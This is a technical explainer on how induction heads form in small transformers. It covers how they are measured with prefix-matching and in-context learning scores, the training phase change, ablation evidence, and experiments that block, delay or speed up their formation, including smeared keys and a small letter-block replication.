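# Blocking, delaying and speeding up induction head formation in small transformers

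## Induction heads and how their formation is measured

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer that continues repeated patterns. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends back to the B and raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which reverse-engineered transformers of at most two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported that the heads appear abruptly, early in training, during the same short period in which a model becomes much better at in-context learning, the ability to use the text it has already read.

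The coincidence is a rare link between an event visible on a training curve and a mechanism that researchers can trace through a model's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks, uses induction heads as a case study for features, for circuits and for learning dynamics. Experimenters have also learned to block the event, delay it or bring it forward. What such an experiment shows about in-context learning depends on which part of the mechanism it changed and how the experimenters measured the result, so the report describes the mechanism and the measures first.

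### What an attention head reads and writes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss one nat lower on a token means the model gave that token about 2.7 times the probability.

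Each position in the network has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as a learned representation of the token at that position, and each layer reads from it and adds the result of its computation back in. The induction circuit depends on two properties of the stream that Elhage and colleagues point out. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and the vector is large enough (hundreds of dimensions even in small models) for one position to carry information about several tokens at once.

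Attention heads move information from one position to another. The other main component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time, and "attention-only" models leave it out altogether. For position $i$ a head computes a query from the stream at $i$, and for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

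$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, the $W$ matrices are learned weights and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, which form the head's attention pattern. The query and keys determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what information it brings back from those positions. Because these two functions use different learned weights, researchers can study or interfere with either one alone.

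### Why the circuit takes two layers

In a text such as "A B … A", an induction head has to detect that A came just before B, but a first-layer key contains no information about the preceding token. At the second A, the query of a first-layer head can encode "A". The key at B's position can encode only "B" and perhaps the position number, because no information from other tokens has entered the residual stream there yet. If the earlier text is reordered to "A C B … A", B no longer follows A, but its key still encodes "B", so a head that matches on token identity gives it the same weight.

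Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only transformer amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules about particular triples of tokens in which an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the current one. Skip-trigrams let the model make some use of its context. But the weights store both the table and the skip-trigrams as facts about particular tokens, so they don't apply to a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training, whereas the induction rule works for any A and B.

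With two layers, the key at B's position can include the missing fact, that the token before B was A. A head in the first layer, called the previous-token head, attends from B's position to the token just before it and writes that token's identity into B's residual stream. The stream then holds B's own identity and the previous token's identity in separate subspaces. When the second A arrives, a head in the second layer forms a query that encodes "A". Its key matrix reads the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at B's position also encodes "A". The query and key match, and most of the attention goes to B. The value there carries B's identity, and the head's output raises B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

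B's identity does not affect whether the head attends to it, but it is all that the head copies. Researchers call this arrangement K-composition because the earlier head feeds the later head's key. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) also describes a second route, which, like K-composition, needs two layers. In this route, a first-layer head at the second A attends to the first A and copies back its position, and the second-layer head uses that position, moved one step forward, as its query. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this route in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, but their own models could not use it because those models never add position information to the residual stream.

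In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of how well the simple description fits a trained network. His group replaced a head's attention pattern in two-layer attention-only models with an idealised one, then compared the increase in loss with the increase from deleting the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to the first token of the text and to exact "A B … A" matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The simple description therefore captures the previous-token head almost completely but misses a fair amount of what a real induction head does.

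### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a network, researchers feed it a sequence of random tokens, repeat the sequence, and record where each head attends during the repeat. They use random tokens because knowledge of language doesn't help with them. On ordinary text, a head might attend to a word merely because that word often comes next, which would look like induction.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, from each token of the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy:

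$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{d \in R}\ \sum_{\substack{s < d \\ x_{s-1} = x_d}} A_{d,s}$$

$R$ is the set of positions in the second copy, $x_d$ is the token at position $d$, and the inner sum is over the positions $s$ whose preceding token is $x_d$. Suppose the sequence is K P T R K P T R, and a head has the attention weights in the last column.

| Position in second copy | Token | Target position | Token at target | Attention to target |
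|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K | 2 | P | 0.9 |
| 6 | P | 3 | T | 0.8 |
| 7 | T | 4 | R | 0.7 |
| 8 | R | 5 | K | 0.6 |

The score is the mean of the last column, 0.75. A perfect previous-token head would score 0 here, and so would a head that always attends to the earlier copy of the current token, since neither attends to the targets. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.16 on this short example but only about 0.014 on a sequence of 50 tokens followed by its repeat, so a score of 0.3 on a long sequence is far above chance.

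The test sequences differ between papers. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of 25 random tokens after a start-of-sequence token and averaged over ten such sequences. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a repeated sequence of 50 tokens and four random seeds. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests a model that handles both speech and text on four copies of 50 tokens. It averages over only the last three copies, because tokens in the first have no earlier occurrence to match. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) also uses four copies of 50 tokens, and reports that in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more and a few reach 0.98.

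Besides sequence length, papers differ in the target and the denominator they use for the score. Ji-An and colleagues divide the head's attention on the targets by its total attention over the prompt. If that total includes the first copy, which has no targets, even a perfect head scores only about one half on a sequence shown twice. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes the score as attention from the second A to the first A, which is the wrong target under the definition above. Olsson and colleagues' method notes at one point have the head attending to the tokens that preceded the earlier copy, although their definition and the rest of the paper use the token that followed it. Comparing when induction heads form in two papers therefore requires checking the target and the denominator before comparing thresholds.

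Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to copy as well as match prefixes, meaning that it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. They score copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two properties usually go together, more so in small models. But in their models of more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well and had negative copying scores, so they lowered the odds of the token they attended to. A high prefix-matching score alone therefore doesn't show that a head helps predict the next token.

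### The in-context learning score

The second measure concerns the whole model. Later tokens in a text are easier to predict than early ones, because there is more to go on, and the size of the gain says how much the model gets out of its context. Write $L(n)$ for the average loss on the $n$th token of a text. The in-context learning score is

$$L(50) - L(500)$$

in nats, so that a higher number means that the model gains more from context. Olsson and colleagues print the difference both ways round in different places, and some of their plots therefore run downwards as models improve; the sign here is always the one above. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token roughly one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the sense of a geometric mean.

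"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls the choice of tokens 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token, a text's language and type are clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token samples. Other choices of position gave similar results.

The score can be misleading because it is a difference between two losses. It increases when the loss at position 500 falls, but also when the loss at position 50 rises. It also doesn't show differences in absolute quality. After the change in training that the next pages describe, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model score about the same, although the larger model predicts better at every position. Most of its advantage arises within the first ten tokens and then cancels in the subtraction.

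"In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, a usage that became the more popular one after OpenAI's GPT-3. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by a new case, and the experimenter counts right answers. Few-shot accuracy tests one chosen task at a time, while the in-context learning score pools everything that makes later text easier to predict, from repeated surnames to the author's style. Later experiments suggest that the score mostly tracks copying. A model could improve on one measure without improving on the other.

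Few-shot tasks can be extractive or abstractive, and the difference matters for induction heads. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt, as when the model has to pick out the one fruit from a list of words. In an abstractive task, the model must produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as the capital of a new country after a few pairs of countries and capitals. Literal copying could in principle solve the fruit task but not the capital task.

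### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. Twelve were small models of one to six layers, half of them attention-only and half with MLPs. Another twelve had the same designs but trained only on internet books. Six were "full-scale" models with 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The other four tested smeared keys, a change that mixes each token's key with the previous token's key. The small models trained for 10,000 steps, about 10 billion tokens, and the team saved a snapshot every 50 steps.

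In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats at first, then climbed to about 0.4 within a narrow window and stayed there. The paper puts the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models is perhaps 1 to 2% of training. (Its notes on the small models give an earlier range, about 1 to 3 billion.) Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, as some heads that had shown no induction behaviour began to show it strongly. The loss curve had a bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster, and this was the only part of the curve that was not convex. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much from context.

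They also looked at which predictions changed, using the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Models after the phase change were better at predicting the ending of "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared in the passage. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley" and they expected it again. This mistake suggests that the models had learned to repeat whatever followed a word last time, rather than only improving at language modelling in general.

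Something in the training schedule might have triggered the phase change. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, dropped at about 5 billion tokens, too late to explain the change in the small models. The learning rate ramped up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the period when the small models changed. One-layer models went through the same ramp without a phase change, so the ramp can't cause one alone, though it may well affect the timing. The models' agreement on timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The books-only models also went through the phase change, so it doesn't depend on one particular dataset.

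Olsson and colleagues list further reasons for doubt. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, with gaps that double each time, so two separate events can easily look simultaneous. A common cause is a more troubling possibility. The phase change may be the point when a network first learns to make heads in different layers work together, and induction heads may be only the most easily spotted result. A constant score afterwards doesn't prove that the mechanism stays constant either, because the loss at position 50 keeps improving, and the same gain over a better baseline may require a different mechanism.

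### Removing heads from finished models

Deleting a head gives more direct evidence than watching it form. Olsson and colleagues took a saved snapshot of a model, set one head's output to zero, ran the model on 10,000 examples without further training, and recorded how the losses changed. They repeated this for each head in each snapshot of the small models, more than 50,000 ablations in all.

Their main results come from a "pattern-preserving" version. The experimenter runs the intact model and records every attention pattern, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to use the recorded patterns. In an attention-only model, this makes the effect of removing a head close to a simple subtraction. A previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by shaping the induction head's keys, and hence its attention pattern. The procedure restores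 that pattern, so it detects the induction head's effect but largely misses the previous-token head's.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing one of these heads also shifted the model's predictions in the opposite direction to the phase change, as if partly undoing it. Removing most other heads raised the score. This can happen because the score is a difference, and a model that has lost some of its ordinary ability to predict can gain more from context.

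Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP may depend on two heads and work tolerably with either, or it may break when a head's output is removed even if that output had no real role. Removing heads one at a time can also understate the importance of heads that duplicate each other. Among other oddities, removing one induction head in the six-layer MLP model moved the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations conclusive for small attention-only models and suggestive for small models with MLPs. They ran none on the full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size.

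### The 2022 hypothesis

From this evidence they conjectured that induction heads might be the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying probably couldn't account for that much, so they proposed that the same circuit, working on more abstract representations, completes approximate patterns: it finds something similar to A earlier in the text and predicts something similar to what followed. A few heads in their 13-billion-parameter model fit this idea. One passed the random-token test with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another scored 0.94 and, on made-up lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such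 heads exist but not how much of the model's in-context learning they account for.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own case, taking the best argument available for each claim:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
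| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades seem fair for the score they used, but the weakest is for the claim most readers care about, that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in large models. That claim rests on curves that move together and on the resemblance between small and large networks. Olsson and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and indirect. The alternative that worries them most is that larger models have room for many kinds of cooperating heads. If these all form during the phase change, heads other than induction heads could account for more of the improvement. Both explanations predict the same curves in a normal training run, so later researchers have had to intervene in training to tell them apart.

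## What blocking or delaying induction heads can test

The claim that induction heads are a prerequisite for in-context learning can mean several things. Four of these meanings matter here, and each needs its own intervention, because an experiment that supports one may have no bearing on another.

### Four senses of "prerequisite"

An architecture may be unable to express a circuit if it lacks some part. For example, a one-layer attention-only model can't contain an induction circuit, whatever its weights. Proving that an architecture can't express a circuit requires working out what its layers can compute. A failed training run is weaker evidence, since suitable weights may exist that training never reached, but one successful run shows that the architecture can express the circuit.

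Training may also fail to find a circuit that the architecture can express. A two-layer model can express an induction circuit, but it might never form one if its training text rarely repeats. An experimenter can test this by removing the factor thought to be necessary during training while leaving the architecture unchanged. This may delay learning instead of preventing it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that networks with a single working head in the second layer still learned their task, but later.

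Most people are interested in the developmental claim that some later ability, such as few-shot learning, appears only if induction heads form first. Researchers can test this by blocking or delaying the heads and observing what happens to the ability. Whether a finished model uses its induction heads for a given task is a separate question, whatever role the heads played in training.

| What "A is a prerequisite for B" can mean | Example | Intervention | Result against the claim |
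|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture can't express B without A | A second layer, for the induction circuit | Train a model whose design lacks A | B forms anyway |
| Training doesn't find B without A | Repeated text, for the induction circuit | Remove A during training, same architecture | B still forms |
| B appears only if A formed first | Induction heads, for few-shot learning | Block or delay A during training | B appears on time and at full strength |
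| The finished model uses A to do B | Induction heads, for completing a repeated name | Ablate A in the finished model | B is unharmed, and no other component has filled in for A |

### Why ablating a finished model is not enough

Ablating a component in a finished model shows whether that model, at that point in training, does worse without it. Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the formation of induction heads caused an ability to develop. A component may be essential for learning but unnecessary afterwards, so ablating it later has no effect. Or the model may depend on a component now, even though it would have managed if that component had never formed. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares this second possibility to the human tailbone. A structure may lose its purpose early in training, but by then the rest of the network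 has adapted to it and can't easily recover from its removal.

Chen and colleagues tested development directly, using a different kind of head. Some heads in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours. These heads appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They then added a loss term that penalised attention between grammatical neighbours throughout training, and in other runs a term that rewarded it. They trained each version from three random starting points (seeds).

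After 100,000 steps, the ordinary models preferred the grammatical sentence in 74% of test pairs and the suppressed models in 67%, with standard errors of two or three points. The models with the reward also scored 74%, even though they had the worst loss on ordinary text, at 2.39 compared with 2.02 for the suppressed models and 1.77 for the ordinary ones. An extra loss term can therefore damage a model badly without lowering its grammar score, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for the drop in the suppressed models.

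Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used both methods to study how well a language model's word probabilities help predict the time people spend reading each word. This fit gets worse after a certain point in training. On most of their reading datasets, it peaked at about the time when induction heads and syntax heads form. They first ablated heads one at a time in saved models from around that point. They computed 200 correlations between how specialised a head was and how removing it changed the fit, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

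Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer models with the GPT-2 architecture, adding a penalty on induction-style attention. Prefix-matching scores fell almost to zero, the in-context learning score dropped, and the later decline in fit shrank on some reading datasets but not others. A penalty on syntactic attention reduced the decline more consistently. Ablation alone would have suggested that induction heads had little to do with the decline, but the training runs suggest that their formation changes what the model learns next. The evidence is uneven, and Aoyama and Wilcox warn that suppressing the heads may not suppress everything that normally develops with them.

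Ablating every saved snapshot, instead of only the last, gives a causal test of each one. But as Singh and colleagues argue, the series of ablations still describes a training run that nobody altered, so it can't show that the growth of one part drove the growth of another.

### Events that share a cause

Evidence from timing has a similar weakness, because induction heads and better use of context may both result from the network's layers starting to work together. An intervention can test for such a shared cause only if it acts on the induction circuit without affecting that cause.

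Aoyama and Wilcox's results on batch size, the number of training texts behind each update, show why changing when one event happens isn't enough to show that it causes another. When they changed the batch size, the induction heads formed after a different number of tokens, because the timing depends on the number of updates as well as the amount of text. The peak in the fit to reading times moved too, and across all their models the two events stayed together over three orders of magnitude in training length. This is much stronger evidence of a correlation than a single coincidence would be. But batch size affects how everything in the network learns, so two events with a common cause would also have moved together.

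### Setting up the comparison

The onset time needs a definition before the main runs begin, because the choice can create or hide a delay. Aoyama and Wilcox take the first snapshot at which a measure $f$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Chen and colleagues look instead for the sharpest upward bend in the curve, comparing the change over the next $\Delta$ steps with the change over the previous $\Delta$:

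$$t_{\text{threshold}} = \min\{t : f(t) > \theta\}$$

$$t_{\text{bend}} = \arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Suppose that the best prefix-matching score in two runs develops as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Step | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated run | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Treated run | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

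With a threshold of 0.3, the onset moves from step 6,000 to step 8,000. With $\Delta$ at 1,000 steps, the sharpest bend is at step 5,000 in both runs. The treatment slowed the rise without delaying its start, which a report giving only one of the two onsets would miss. The threshold measure is less sensitive to noise, so it is a sensible main measure, with the bend reported beside it. Researchers can use small pilot runs to set the threshold well above the chance level for the test sequence and well below the height that untreated models reach. A run that never crosses the threshold should be reported as "no onset by the end of training", since dropping it would make the treatment look weaker than it was. No definition can locate an onset more finely than the gap between snapshots. Aoyama and Wilcox saved their models every 0.5 billion tokens in the later part of training, so a delay of 0.2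 billion tokens may not show up.

Several seeds are necessary because two runs can differ by chance. Barez and colleagues cite work in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. Chen and colleagues used three seeds per setting. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports the largest experiment on blocking induction, which used one seed.

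Each seed works best as a pair of runs, one treated and one untreated, that start from the same weights and read the same tokens in the same order, so that only the treatment differs. The token order should change between pairs, because a quirk of one order could otherwise be mistaken for a general result. Both runs in a pair also need the same batch size and number of steps, because batch size alone can shift the onset of induction heads. The forked run that Barez and colleagues describe applies the same idea with less compute. The experimenter trains one model to a point before the expected onset, copies it, and treats only one of the copies.

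Experiments should measure attention and copying separately, particularly when the treatment acts on attention. Penalizing attention to the induction target lowers the prefix-matching score almost by definition, so a low score confirms only that the penalty worked. The network might still repeat sequences some other way. A model can also attend to the right token without relying on it. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models could still access grammatical information through other pathways after an intervention disrupted the heads most closely associated with it. For induction, a direct check is the model's loss on the second copy of a random sequence, which falls only if the model has learned to repeat what it read.

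A matched control is a run that disturbs training as much as the treatment does without affecting induction. For an attention penalty, the control could apply the same penalty to attention on randomly chosen earlier tokens. The same penalty strength doesn't guarantee the same disturbance, so the experimenter has to check that both runs raise the loss equally on text without repeats. On repeated text, the treated model should do worse, and tuning the control to match its loss there would cancel the effect under study. For loss masking, the natural control leaves an equal share of randomly chosen tokens out of the loss.

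A delay experiment also requires choosing when to stop the treatment. When Chen and colleagues lifted their penalty after 3,000 steps, the models were slightly better than untreated ones at step 100,000, though this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty lasted much longer, the syntax heads never appeared suddenly as they usually do. The worst models came from runs where the penalty ended during a different abrupt change. If induction heads behave similarly, an ability may fail to appear after a long block because the period when it could develop has passed, for reasons unrelated to the heads. An experiment with a single stopping time wouldn't reveal this. With permanent blocking, a model has the rest of training to find another solution. Chen and colleagues saw this happen for some grammatical abilities, so the result can depend on how long the experimenter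 waits.

### An invented example

In a made-up experiment on a two-layer model, the best prefix-matching score in untreated runs crosses its threshold at step 5,000. The in-context learning score bends upwards at the same step and levels off at 0.4 nats. The treatment penalises attention to induction targets for the first 8,000 steps, and induction onset moves to step 9,000. A control with an equal penalty on random earlier tokens leaves both events at step 5,000. The results agree across five pairs of seeds. The conclusion depends on how the in-context learning score behaves in the treated runs.

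(a) The score also doesn't improve until step 9,000. This supports the developmental claim that the improvement depends on the induction circuit, and the control makes a general slowdown unlikely. A shared cause remains possible, because the penalty may have held back cooperation between layers in general, not just induction heads. The experimenter could check whether other pairs of cooperating heads formed on schedule, or delay induction by a method that doesn't act on attention at all. If the score mostly measures copying, its delay shows little more than that copying needs the copying circuit, and the experimenter would need separate curves for few-shot tasks.

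(b) The score still rises to the full 0.4 at step 5,000. This counts against the claim that in-context learning depends on induction heads, and it suggests that the two events coincided in ordinary training because of a common cause. But the heads might have been contributing without crossing the threshold, for example as several weak heads whose effects add up. The model's loss on repeated random sequences at step 7,000 would help to settle this. If the model already continues them well, the circuit or a substitute was in place, and the treatment delayed only its detection. If it can't, the result is strong evidence against dependence.

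(c) The score rises at step 5,000 but reaches only 0.2. Part of the improvement then seems not to need induction heads. Olsson and colleagues applied the same reasoning to speeding up formation. If induction heads were one of several major causes, making them easier to form should bring forward only some of the improvement. A second rise to 0.4 when the heads form at step 9,000 would point to two separate contributions. A score that stays at 0.2 would mean that the late heads failed to supply the missing half, either because the penalty did lasting harm or because the heads formed too late in training to help. The experimenter also has to look at the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens separately, because a better prediction of the 50th alone would shrink the score.

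## Changing the architecture: layer count and smeared keys

The easiest way to stop an induction circuit from forming is to train a model with only one attention layer. With ordinary attention, the circuit needs two layers because first-layer keys carry no information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues changed the keys of a one-layer model to include that information and checked whether the phase change appeared.

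### Removing the second layer

In the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the one-layer model's loss first diverges from the deeper models' losses at the phase change. The one-layer model has heads that copy, but it has no way to choose the right token to copy. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the missing induction heads may explain an earlier finding by Kaplan and colleagues that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's size and its loss) as deeper ones.

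*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports the same contrast on artificial data, in which some pairs of tokens go together throughout the dataset and others only within a single sequence. One-layer models did not reliably predict the sequence-specific pairs, while two-layer models did so by developing an induction head.

Making the head bigger doesn't help. In *Phase Space Attention*, a preprint from the chip company Qualcomm, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) consider a text of random tokens that contains "A B" once and ends in a second A. They derive an upper limit of $1/(n-1)$ on the probability that the head gives B the most attention, where $n$ is the number of earlier positions. The limit holds however long the head's vectors are, but it assumes that B could be anywhere, so it doesn't apply to data in which B's position is predictable.

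A one-layer model can do the task if it is large enough, but how large depends on the measure used. Maitra and colleagues cite a theorem by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that the number of bits per head must grow in proportion to the context length. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can*, a theoretical paper on transformers and random sequences, a one-layer model must be exponentially large to predict the next token from what followed earlier occurrences of the current one, while a two-layer model can do this efficiently.

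Changing the layer count is still not a clean intervention, because a second layer allows every kind of interaction between heads in different layers, not only induction. Olsson and colleagues call the one-layer result "pretty weak evidence by itself" for this reason.

An informal experiment in *1 layer induction heads and some research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to isolating what the second layer contributes. It compared an ordinary one-layer model, an ordinary two-layer model, and a "sequential" model in which one head reads the other's output inside what the post counts as a single layer. One could equally call the sequential model a two-layer model with one head per layer. Each training sequence repeated a random block of 16 to 48 tokens from a vocabulary of 256.

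The sequential model formed an induction head slightly before the two-layer model did, but the two-layer model then overtook it, with a higher induction score and a lower loss. The experimenter guesses that the two-layer model does better because it rescales the residual stream between its heads, but the post includes no test of this. So the circuit needs one attention step to follow another, but it doesn't seem to need a full second layer.

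The ordinary one-layer model's loss on the repeated part fell from about 5.7 nats to 2.8, roughly what a model would score by guessing evenly among 16 tokens. But its induction score, a measure much like the prefix-matching score, never rose much above 0.06. Both heads spread their attention over a broad region about one block-length back, which often contains the right answer. A reader of the post objected that a model can continue periodic text by working out the period, without matching any tokens. The one-layer model seems to have learned to do this roughly. An experimenter who looked only at the loss could have concluded that the model had partly learned induction despite having only one layer.

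### How smeared keys work

Smeared keys lift the block by putting the missing information into the key directly. Each head $h$ has one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, which a sigmoid function turns into a weight $s$ between 0 and 1. The head then replaces each key with a mixture of the key at that position and the key one position earlier:

$$s = \sigma(\alpha^h), \qquad k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

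The first token has no predecessor and keeps its own key. Queries and values don't change, so a head that attends to B still copies B. The models have 12 heads per layer, and the change adds only 12 numbers to a one-layer model, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain any large difference in behaviour.

Take the text "A B … A", and suppose that different tokens have keys of length one at right angles to each other. The query at the second A points along A's key and has a length (or scale) of $\beta$. The smeared key at the earlier A contains A's own key with weight $s$. The smeared key at B contains A's key too, as the predecessor, with weight $1-s$. The two match scores are

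$$\text{score at A} = \beta s, \qquad \text{score at B} = \beta(1-s)$$

and if the softmax covers only these two positions, B's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{\beta(1-s)}}{e^{\beta s}+e^{\beta(1-s)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-2s)}}$$

B gets more than half only when $s$ is below one half. With a higher $s$, the head prefers the earlier copy of A and would predict "A A". The table gives some values for a scale of 10. Its last column adds 500 unrelated earlier tokens, each with a score of 0. (The second A can also attend to itself, with the same score as the earlier A. The table leaves that out.)

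| $s$ | Score at earlier A | Score at B | B's share, two positions | B's share, with 500 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |

B gets the most attention once $s$ falls below one half, but in a long text the head needs a much lower $s$, or a larger scale, to work well.

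Real keys aren't at right angles, so the threshold of one half is only approximate. But the example shows that a smeared head can't fully ignore the current token unless $s$ goes to zero. It uses the same key weights for the current and previous tokens, so only the size of $s$ distinguishes "A is here" from "A was just before here". An ordinary induction head can read the two tokens' identities separately.

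Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into five steps, and the previous-token head performs the first two. Smeared keys supply these two steps almost completely, so the head only has to learn a low $s$ for them. It still has to learn the matching and the final copying. Researchers can also supply the first two steps in a two-layer model by clamping, which the next section describes.

### What Olsson and colleagues predicted and found

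The prediction was that smeared one-layer models would go through a phase change and that deeper ones might do so earlier. If induction heads were one of several causes of the improvement in in-context learning, only part of that improvement would shift.

Olsson and colleagues trained one- and two-layer smeared models, each alongside an ordinary control trained the same way. The one-layer smeared model went through a phase change and gained in-context learning, but its control did neither. The two-layer smeared model went through its phase change earlier than its control. They describe the shift in in-context learning as precisely matching the shift in induction heads, which supports the view that the heads account for most of the improvement.

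The paper plots the shift without quantifying it, though its snapshots are close enough together to reveal a modest shift. It also states that in-context learning forms earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but according to its notes on the models, it presents smeared keys only at one and two layers, so nothing in its analysis supports the claim about larger models.

Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models, with or without MLPs, and weak for large ones, both for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it. "Weak" seems generous for large models, since they did not smear the keys of any. For small models, the one-layer result is stronger evidence than the two-layer result. With one run per design, the earlier onset in the two-layer model could be due to chance, but chance is much less likely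 to explain a phase change in a one-layer model, which never has one without smeared keys.

### What the result supports

The smeared model showed the jump in in-context learning with only one layer, so a large gain in in-context learning doesn't require composition between layers, at least in a model this small. This is some evidence against the idea that the phase change reflects layers learning to compose in general.

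It is less certain that the gain came from induction in particular, because smeared keys help with any lookup that depends on two adjacent tokens. For example, if "Mr Patel" appears near the top of an interview, a smeared head at the start of a later line could attend to the token that followed "Mr" and raise the probability of "Patel". This isn't induction, because the head isn't continuing from an earlier copy of the current token. An ordinary one-layer head can't do it, because the key for "Patel" doesn't record that "Mr" came before it. Lookups like this would make late tokens easier to predict, so they would raise the in-context learning score, as induction heads do.

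Two checks would help separate these. One is to ablate the heads with high prefix-matching scores in the finished smeared model and measure how much of the gain remains. The other is to train a control model that mixes each key with the key two positions back instead of one. Its heads would have the same 12 extra numbers and as much extra context, but a match on A would lead them to the token after B. If that model gained nearly as much, the gain would be due to richer keys in general.

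Whatever controls are used, smearing can't show what happens to in-context learning when induction heads are missing or late, because it makes induction easier and so makes the heads form earlier in a model that could already form the circuit. The one-layer comparison comes closer to showing this, but the ordinary one-layer model also lacks every other adjacent-token lookup. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are "the *minimal mechanism* for greatly increased in-context learning". That is reasonable if "minimal" means the least that was enough in small models.

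### A small replication with letter blocks

An independent experimenter tried smeared keys on a much smaller scale, with attention-only models of 5,000 to 10,000 parameters and four heads per layer. The models trained for 10,000 steps on sequences that each consisted of a random block of six letters repeated four times, as in ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF.

A one-layer model with smeared keys reached a test loss of 1.24, against 1.40 for an ordinary two-layer model. The first block is unpredictable, but a model that copied perfectly from the second block onwards would reach roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so neither model had fully learned the task. Judged by test loss, though, the smeared layer was a good substitute for two ordinary ones.

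The experimenter then tested both models on strings that had not appeared in training. Each string started with two different blocks, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF. A model could continue by repeating the whole string from the start or by repeating the more recent block.

| Continuation of XYZRSTABCDEF | Loss, smeared one-layer model | Loss, ordinary two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST (the earlier block) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
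| ABCDEFABCDEF (the more recent block) | 0.73 | 6.42 |

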